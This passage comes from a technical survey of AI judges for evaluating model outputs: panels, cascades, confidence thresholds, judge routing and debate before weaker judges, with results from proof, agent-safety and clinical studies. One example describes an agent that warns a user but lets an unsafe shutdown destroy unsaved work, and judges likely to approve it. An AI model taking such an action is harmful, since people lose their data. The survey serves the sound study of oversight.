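| 600 held-out proofs | DeepSeek, 87.8% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
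| ProofBench | Gemma, 90.3% | 91.3% | 89.4% |

The majority beat the best member only on ProofBench. But a team that picked GPT-OSS because it did best on the first 200 proofs would have done worse than the majority on all 1,000 (84.2%) and on ProofBench (88.3%). As in the Cohere study, the panel mainly protected against choosing the wrong judge.

Requiring all three judges to pass a proof looked better than a majority vote at first, but the idea came from the same data. Before grading the 600 held-out proofs, the researcher recorded a prediction that unanimity would win. It tied with majority voting on those proofs and did worse on ProofBench. Its more reliable effect was to reduce wrong passes. Across all 1,000 proofs, experts had also passed 85.5% of the proofs that the unanimous panel passed, compared with 74.4% of those that the majority passed. But the unanimous panel passed only 77.7%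 of the proofs the experts had passed, while the majority passed 91.2%.

Running one model several times provided much of the benefit of unanimity. When a proof was accepted only if GPT-OSS passed it in all three separate runs, agreement with the experts reached 88.8%, compared with an average of 85.1% for one run and 84.7% for a majority vote across runs. GPT-OSS was somewhat lenient, and requiring unanimity corrected this by making the judging stricter, which a majority vote did not do.

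Even so, about one in seven of the unanimous panel's passes was wrong by the experts' grades. Most of these 45 proofs were borderline, since 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5, which the judges couldn't give. When GPT-5.5 reviewed 40 of the panel's disagreements with the experts without seeing either side's grade, it agreed with the experts on 22 and with the panel on 18. Some of its decisions depended on a convention, such as whether an olympiad proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A judge that hasn't been told which convention applies can't determine it by reasoning longer.

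The reference solution probably explains much of the cheap models' success. According to the paper, Naik and colleagues found that without one, cheap judges trailed leading models by about 10%. Judging without a reference is closer to the situation Maurice had in mind, where the judge has to work out for itself whether an argument holds.

### Judging what an agent does

An agent's run is harder to judge than a proof because the right action can depend on small details of the situation. In one scenario from *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight while video-editing software is still running. The system will force the shutdown without warning. The agent notices that data could be lost and tells the user to save any work, but doesn't stop the shutdown. A judge that looks for signs of caution could easily approve this run, even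 though the agent's action is unsafe.

Shang and colleagues cut agent runs off at a critical moment and had a model write the next thought and action. Judges then answered three questions: how well the agent recognised the risk (four levels), what kind of action it took (six categories), and whether that action was safe. For the safety question, the judges received an explanation of the scenario's risk. People labelled 243 examples, each about one of the three questions, and five models judged the same examples.

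The reported percentages make the panel of five look better than its best member, by 76.5% to 74.1%. But the panel's figure leaves out 17 examples on which its vote was tied, while the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best member, covers all 243. Converting the percentages into correct labels, with ties counted as failures, gives a fairer comparison:

| Judge | Risk recognition (82) | Kind of action (77) | Safety (84) | Total (243) |
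|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 58 | 65 | 172 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 65 | 62 | 180 |
| Panel of five | 45 | 62 | 66 | 173 |

On safety, where there were no ties, the panel beat Claude Opus by a single example. Gemini did better than the panel on the other two questions. On the 226 examples where the panel reached a verdict, it was right on 173 and Gemini on 169, but Gemini was also right on 11 of the 17 ties. A panel that chooses among several categories needs a good way to settle ties.

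Shang and colleagues used a smaller panel of Gemini, Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 for the rest of their work. That panel got 174 labels right, again counting ties as failures. The best of the ten possible three-model panels got 181 right, one more than Gemini alone. Finding that panel required the same human labels used to score it.

Repeated votes wouldn't have helped much either, because Claude Opus repeated nearly all its mistakes when rerun at temperature 0. It gave the same safety verdict in three separate runs on 98.8% of the examples but matched the human label on only 77.4%.

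The number of judges that agreed was more useful than the panel's verdict itself. The panel's label was right on 84 of 86 examples when all five judges agreed, but on only 89 of 140 when just a majority did. Unanimity was much less reliable in Kohli's MNLI test, so a team would have to measure its reliability on their own task. Shang and colleagues deliberately included contested cases, which probably makes all the judges look worse than they would on typical runs.

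### Judging clinical work

Studies of expert work often compare a panel of AI judges with people rather than with the panel's best member. In the largest clinical example here, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, a jury of three models made more than 10,000 evaluations of diagnoses for patients at a Johannesburg hospital. Panels of two specialists had written the reference diagnoses for 300 patients, a process too slow to use on every model's output.

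The jury's scores for diagnostic accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the specialists' scores. A second human panel, which rescored 30 of the cases, reached only 0.40. For the quality of clinical reasoning, the correlations were 0.66 for the jury and 0.31 for the second panel. Both worked without the patients' records and compared a model's output with the specialists' reference. The results therefore show that the jury was good at this comparison, which doesn't require diagnosing the patient.

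These results don't show that the jury needed three members. Each juror independently ranked GPT-5.1 first among the ten models and the hospital's routine diagnoses last, so any one juror's rankings would have supported the main findings. The jury scored about one point lower than humans on a five-point scale. Calibrating the jurors against human scores removed that gap, but it also pushed many scores towards the maximum of 5 and shrank the difference between the best and worst results from 29% to 13%.

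The specialists' diagnoses weren't always right either. Senior doctors reviewed 20 cases in which the specialists and the diagnostic models disagreed most, and tended to side with the models. If a specialist's diagnosis is wrong, a single judge or a whole panel that uses it as the reference will mark the correct diagnosis as wrong.

*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how well chatbots support people in a crisis, shows how much human labelling can go into choosing a panel. Three clinicians labelled responses to 75 tasks, and the researchers compared all 455 possible three-judge panels with those labels. The best panel (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro) had an average kappa of 0.732 with the individual clinicians, compared with 0.640 among the clinicians themselves. Picking the best panel this way could have inflated its kappa, but the kappa was still 0.726 when the researchers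 chose panels on some tasks and tested them on others.

A panel can agree with clinicians more than clinicians agree with each other without being more expert, because a majority vote reduces the random variation found in one person's labels, as the researchers themselves note. The same point applies to a three-model medical jury by Bedi and colleagues. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports that this jury exceeded the level of agreement between clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a less favourable result from Williams and colleagues, who compared five judges with clinicians. Pooling the judges improved agreement only slightly, and the best judge reproduced human ratings on only some of the eleven criteria.

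Recent leading models can also share a bias on clinical questions. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and tested whether chatbots noticed that information was missing. A good response would ask a question or express uncertainty rather than answer confidently. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the responses. Afrasyab, a doctor, and two independent clinicians labelled 50 of them without knowing which model had written each one.

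The stricter of the two independent clinicians approved 52% of the responses, and the other approved 70%. The four judges approved between 66% and 84%, and averaging them gave 76%, so all four were too lenient by the stricter clinician's standard. Part of that gap reflects disagreement between the clinicians about how much caution a response needs.

The automatic cuts also produced some poor test cases, because 14 of the 33 different prompts behind the 50 responses were still answerable. Afrasyab therefore looked separately at 28 responses to clinical questions where important information was missing. The judges approved 79% of these responses on average, while the three doctors approved 50% by majority vote.

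## Combining cheap panels with a deep judge

A team can combine a panel and a deep judge in a cascade, where cheap judges decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a more expensive judge. This saves money if most cases are clear and the cheap judges can identify them.

### How a cascade works

Suppose a team has to pass or fail a large number of chatbot answers. A cascade handles each answer in four steps:

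1. A cheap judge or a small panel gives a verdict.
2. A program measures how sure that verdict is. With one judge, the signal is usually the probability it assigns to its verdict. With a panel, it is the number of members who agree.
3. The program compares the signal with a threshold, such as 90%, which the team has chosen using labelled examples.
4. If the signal reaches the threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the costlier judge reads the answer without seeing the first verdict, and its own verdict counts.

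If the cheap stage costs c per item, the deep judge costs C, and a share e of the items goes to the deep judge, then

cost per item = c + e × C

This is less than the cost of the deep judge alone only if e is below 1 − c/C. A cheap judge at a hundredth of the deep judge's price saves money even if it sends 98% of the items on to the deep judge. A panel of nine judges, each at a twentieth of the deep judge's price, has to settle at least 45% of the items to break even.

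### What it costs to escalate every disagreement

Kohli's panel of nine judges was unanimous on only 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If each panel judge costs 1 unit and a deep judge costs 20, running the panel on every item and sending the other 681 to the deep judge would cost an average of 9 + 0.681 × 20 = 22.6 units per item, compared with 20 for using the deep judge on everything. The cascade would also accept about 29 wrong verdicts, because 9.1% of the unanimous ones were wrong.

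Kohli reports how often each split of the votes occurred and how often the majority was right, so the same sum is possible for other rules:

| Verdicts accepted without the deep judge | Items sent to the deep judge | Cost per item | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Nine judges, unanimous | 681 | 22.6 | 29 |
| Nine judges, at most one dissenter | 503 | 19.1 | 67 |
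| Nine judges, unanimous, 8–1 or 7–2 | 371 | 16.4 | 116 |
| Three judges, unanimous | 428 | 11.6 | 108 |

The last row is an average over every possible trio of the nine judges. Three judges who must all agree cost less than nine judges under the loosest rule, and they let slightly fewer errors through. Most of the money spent on the six extra judges adds very little here, as expected from a panel worth about two effective votes.

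The last column overstates how much accuracy a team loses by not using the deep judge on every item, because the deep judge would get some of those items wrong too. The best single judge in Kohli's panel was wrong on 282 of the 1,000. If the deep judge makes the same mistakes as the panel, accepting the panel's verdicts early does not lower accuracy.

The program can also make fewer calls by querying the judges one at a time. Under a unanimity rule, a single disagreement sends the item to the deep judge, so the program can stop querying the panel at that point. If the nine judges vote in random order, this takes about 5.3 calls per item on average. The total falls from 22.6 to 18.9 units, with the same 29 errors.

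The drawback is a longer wait for items that go to the deep judge. Suppose a cheap judge takes 2 seconds and the deep judge takes 30. Nine cheap judges can return a unanimous verdict in 2 seconds if they run in parallel, or 18 if they run in sequence. With the parallel panel, the average wait is about 22 seconds, less than the deep judge's 30, although the cascade costs more in total. But the 68% of items that go to the deep judge take 32 seconds, because they wait for the panel first. A live product with a strict time limit might be worse off with a cascade even when the average wait is shorter.

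### A threshold with a guarantee

The calculation leaves open how a team should set the threshold. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method that limits how often the accepted verdicts differ from human ones. It uses about 500 comparisons with human labels:

1. Start with a very strict threshold, so that the judge decides only the pairs it is surest about.
2. Count how often those verdicts differ from the human labels, and calculate an upper bound on the true rate, to allow for luck.
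3. Lower the threshold in small steps, and stop before the bound exceeds the limit.

For example, if 10 of 100 accepted verdicts differ from the human labels, the observed disagreement rate is 10%, but the upper bound is about 15%. That confidence threshold would qualify for a target of 80% agreement but not for 90%. The method sets a threshold for each model in the cascade. If even the strongest model isn't confident enough, the cascade gives no verdict.

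With at least 90% probability, agreement with humans on the decided pairs will reach the target. This guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs come from the same source as the new ones, though the method also held up in a test where different chatbots had written the new responses. The guarantee covers the average over decided pairs, so agreement can be lower on a particular kind of question.

A good confidence signal lets the cascade decide more pairs. Jung and colleagues found that judges' stated probabilities were far too high, so they simulated several human annotators instead. They gave the judge a few examples of one person's preferences, had it judge the new pair, and repeated this with examples from other people. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low.

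These are the results on Chatbot Arena, with costs relative to one GPT-4 call per pair:

| Judges | Target | Agreement on decided pairs | Pairs decided | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | none | 77.8% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 80% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 | 80% | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 85% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 0.66 |
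| The same, five simulated annotators | 85% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 2.85 |

The cascades reach higher agreement with humans than GPT-4 does by leaving out difficult pairs. At the 80% target, the cascade with GPT-4 matches the human verdict on about 62% of all pairs (0.776 × 0.802), compared with 77.8% for GPT-4 alone. The omitted pairs seem to be more subjective. In a test with a 90% target, human annotators agreed with one another 81.5% of the time on the pairs the cascade left undecided and 90.2% of the time on the others. A team that needs a verdict on every pair still needs another judge for the rest.

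The cascade also uses GPT-4 more than its share of verdicts suggests. In the last row, GPT-4 made 17.5% of the decisions, but it also read every pair that was left undecided, so it must have read about 48% of all pairs. The cost of 0.22 in the second row also looks slightly low, because the undecided pairs alone make up 22.4%.

### Uncertainty about unfamiliar items

A judge can be unsure because the responses are nearly equal in quality or because they are unlike anything in its training data. A stronger judge can help with unfamiliar responses, but it can't find a winner when people disagree about which response is better.

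Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a cascade around this distinction. Their cheap judge is a reward model that compares two responses and scores how much better one is. An extra layer measures the pair's distance from the model's training examples, and only pairs beyond a set distance go to a reasoning judge. The reward model decides all other pairs, even when it rates the two responses as nearly equal.

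The cascade is designed for training, where a model produces too many responses for a reasoning judge to evaluate them all. With the same number of calls to the reasoning judge, choosing pairs by this measure gave more accurate preferences and better training results than choosing at random. The potential gain is large on misleading pairs. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style and correctness favor different responses, one leading reward model scored 46.6%, below chance, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9%.

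### JEV with GPT-6 behind it

*JEV-as-a-Judge* reports the most recent detailed test of a cascade. JEV, the quick judge, returns only a decision and a probability for each possible verdict. It costs about 1/277 as much as OpenAI's GPT-6 at low reasoning effort, so a cascade can run it on every pair. JEV judges each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities. If the higher average is below the threshold, GPT-6 decides.

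For the first three rows of the table, the researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs and kept it fixed. The last row is a live test on two new sets of pairs that check correctness, with a separate threshold for each set.

| Test pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Fee relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
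| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Both (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| New pairs, live (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

On the new pairs, where JEV was much weaker, the cascade matched GPT-6 only by sending GPT-6 three-quarters of the work. The saving therefore depends mostly on how many items the cheap judge can settle. JEV does well when the verdict is evident from the text and worse when it has to derive a result, as in maths, code and logic puzzles. Maurice's argument for deep judges concerns work that requires such derivation, where this cascade saves least.

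This cascade beat its own stronger judge on RewardBench, which can happen if the cheap judge is right with high confidence on some items that the stronger judge gets wrong. But some of the lead may come from faulty labels. A team member who couldn't see the labels or verdicts reviewed 29 RewardBench pairs on which JEV and GPT-6 disagreed. The reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on 5, and couldn't decide on 7.

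The cascade also shortened the typical wait. In a live run on 510 of the RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs, it took a median of 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 alone. Pairs that JEV settled took 0.18 seconds, and the others took 2.50 because they waited for both judges. The slowest 5% took more than 4.26 seconds with the cascade and 4.49 without it. On the new pairs, most of which went to GPT-6, the median barely changed (1.87 seconds against 1.91).

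A threshold that works on one kind of item can fail on another. With GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge, the same 96 labelled pairs led to a threshold of 0.7. The cascade beat GPT-5.6 by 0.8 points on RewardBench but trailed it by 4.8 on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the pairs. In simulations, choosing the threshold by observed accuracy lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials. Requiring a cautious estimate of the loss to stay within two points, as in the live test, cut that share to about 5% with around 100 labels.

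A confidence threshold doesn't help when the cheap judge is confidently wrong. On RM-Bench pairs where the worse response was more elaborately written, 7.9% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% where the better response was more elaborate. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 all performed close to chance at detecting false claims in general prose without a reference, yet their average confidence was above 90%.

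Escalation also fails when both judges make the same mistake. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors and repeated the other 15. The overlap was greater in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compared JEV with three inexpensive LLM judges. According to *JEV-as-a-Judge*, those judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, and a cascade of them saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge.

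### Deciding which judges to call

A cascade always consults its judges in the same order. A team with a reward model, a safety classifier, software tests and several LLM judges may do better by calling different ones for different items. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a small labelled sample to sort candidate judges into three roles: copies add nothing to the existing panel, complements improve its verdicts overall, and specialists improve them only on a particular kind of item.

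The role depends on how much a judge improves the panel's predictions. Zhu and colleagues group items by their exact pattern of verdicts and use the share of correct items in each group as the prediction. They measure the panel's error by the average squared difference between prediction and label:

value of a new judge = panel's error without it − panel's error with it

Suppose one judge passes half of all answers, and 80% of those are correct. Predicting an 80% chance of correctness for each passed answer gives a mean squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A second judge splits the passed answers into two equal groups, one 95% correct and the other 65% correct. Using each group's own rate lowers the error to the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.65 × 0.35, which is 0.1375. The second judge therefore reduces the error by 0.0225 on these answers, or about 0.011 over the whole set. A second judge that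 always agreed with the first would not split the passed answers, so it would not reduce the error, even if it were very accurate.

The method adds the most valuable judge, measures the others again, and stops when none adds at least 0.005 on labelled items that it didn't use to make the groups. It then repeats this within each kind of item to find specialists. The kind has to be known before the call, so a program can, for example, send an answer to a safety specialist because a classifier has flagged it, but not because a human later labelled it harmful.

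The table compares this method with the best single judge and a vote of the full panel. LLMBar tests whether judges can tell which response followed an instruction, and includes pairs designed to mislead them. In the maths reasoning test, the judge decides whether the argument is valid. The code test uses programs that may pass the public tests but fail hidden ones.

| Test | Best single judge | Full panel | Selected judges | Cost of selected judges |
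|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| Maths reasoning | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 |
| Code | 97.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 1.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |
| MATH-500 | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 |

One LLM call costs 1 unit and a software test costs 0.1. On Chatbot Arena, the method stopped after one judge because the others added too little. On MATH-500, the full panel of five was the most accurate, so a team that can afford all five judges should probably keep them.

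The selected panel's advantage is mostly that it calls fewer judges. Zhu and colleagues also trained a model to combine all the judges' outputs. Its squared error was lower than the selected panel's in nine of ten settings and practically the same in the tenth, but it had to call every judge. The selected panel also didn't change when they added four exact copies of one judge to the LLMBar pool, while the error of a Dawid–Skene-style jury rose from 0.206 to 0.286 because it counted the copied judge's votes several times.

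The choice of specialists was less stable. The LLMBar specialists that Zhu and colleagues list were chosen in only five or six of ten random splits. A stricter stopping rule, which required a gain of 0.02, raised LLMBar accuracy to 74.4% with two calls per item, so the looser rule probably selected some judges because of noise in the data. The judges were mostly models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the study doesn't test adding a slow reasoning judge to such a panel.

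### Debate before a weaker judge

The judges in all these designs work separately. Letting judges exchange arguments gives each one more information but makes their errors more dependent. Having judges debate and then revise their own verdicts worked badly in the studies by Laddha, Feng and their colleagues. In another form of debate, two models argue and a third only judges.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this with a judge weaker than the debaters. One copy of a strong model answers a question and defends its answer. A second copy, the critic, decides whether the answer is right and argues for that view. The judge reads both copies' arguments and gives a verdict. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge reads only the first copy's answer and defence.

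The questions were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, where a program can check the answer. The table shows how much debate changed macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the arguments itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Judge's own score on the task | Change from debate | Judge checked |
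|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 points | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 points | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 points | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | +14.0 points | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | +15.7 points | 100% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of capability. The table suggests that the ability to check an argument matters more here than the ability to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles but gained as much from debate as a judge that solved 65% of the programming problems.

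One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposed program rejected inputs where s was smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and accepted the program. With the critic, which pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tested n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5, and rejected the program. The judge only had to check one specific claim, which is much easier than finding the flaw.

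A correct criticism doesn't help a judge that doesn't check it. In another case, the critic noticed that a program failed when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly replied that the code handled this case separately, and accepted the program with high confidence. This judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it read only the author's defence, but in only 31% when a critic was added, because it then tended to summarise the criticism instead.

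The critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic had little or no such advantage. If accuracy is all that matters, a team may well do better to let the critic decide. Debate is meant for cases where people don't trust a strong model to approve its own work and want a weaker judge to verify specific claims.

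Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that benefited, judges who read only the answer and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as those who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. One independent criticism followed by a verdict therefore seems to work as well as a full debate, and it takes less compute.

The evidence comes from only five pairings, and the gains depend partly on the comparison. The original prompt had made the judge too sceptical under consultancy, so the Qwen3.5 gain shrank with a simpler prompt, though it remained statistically significant. Final answers in maths were also a poor test, since models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps. A critic could then refute the reasoning without showing that the answer was wrong.
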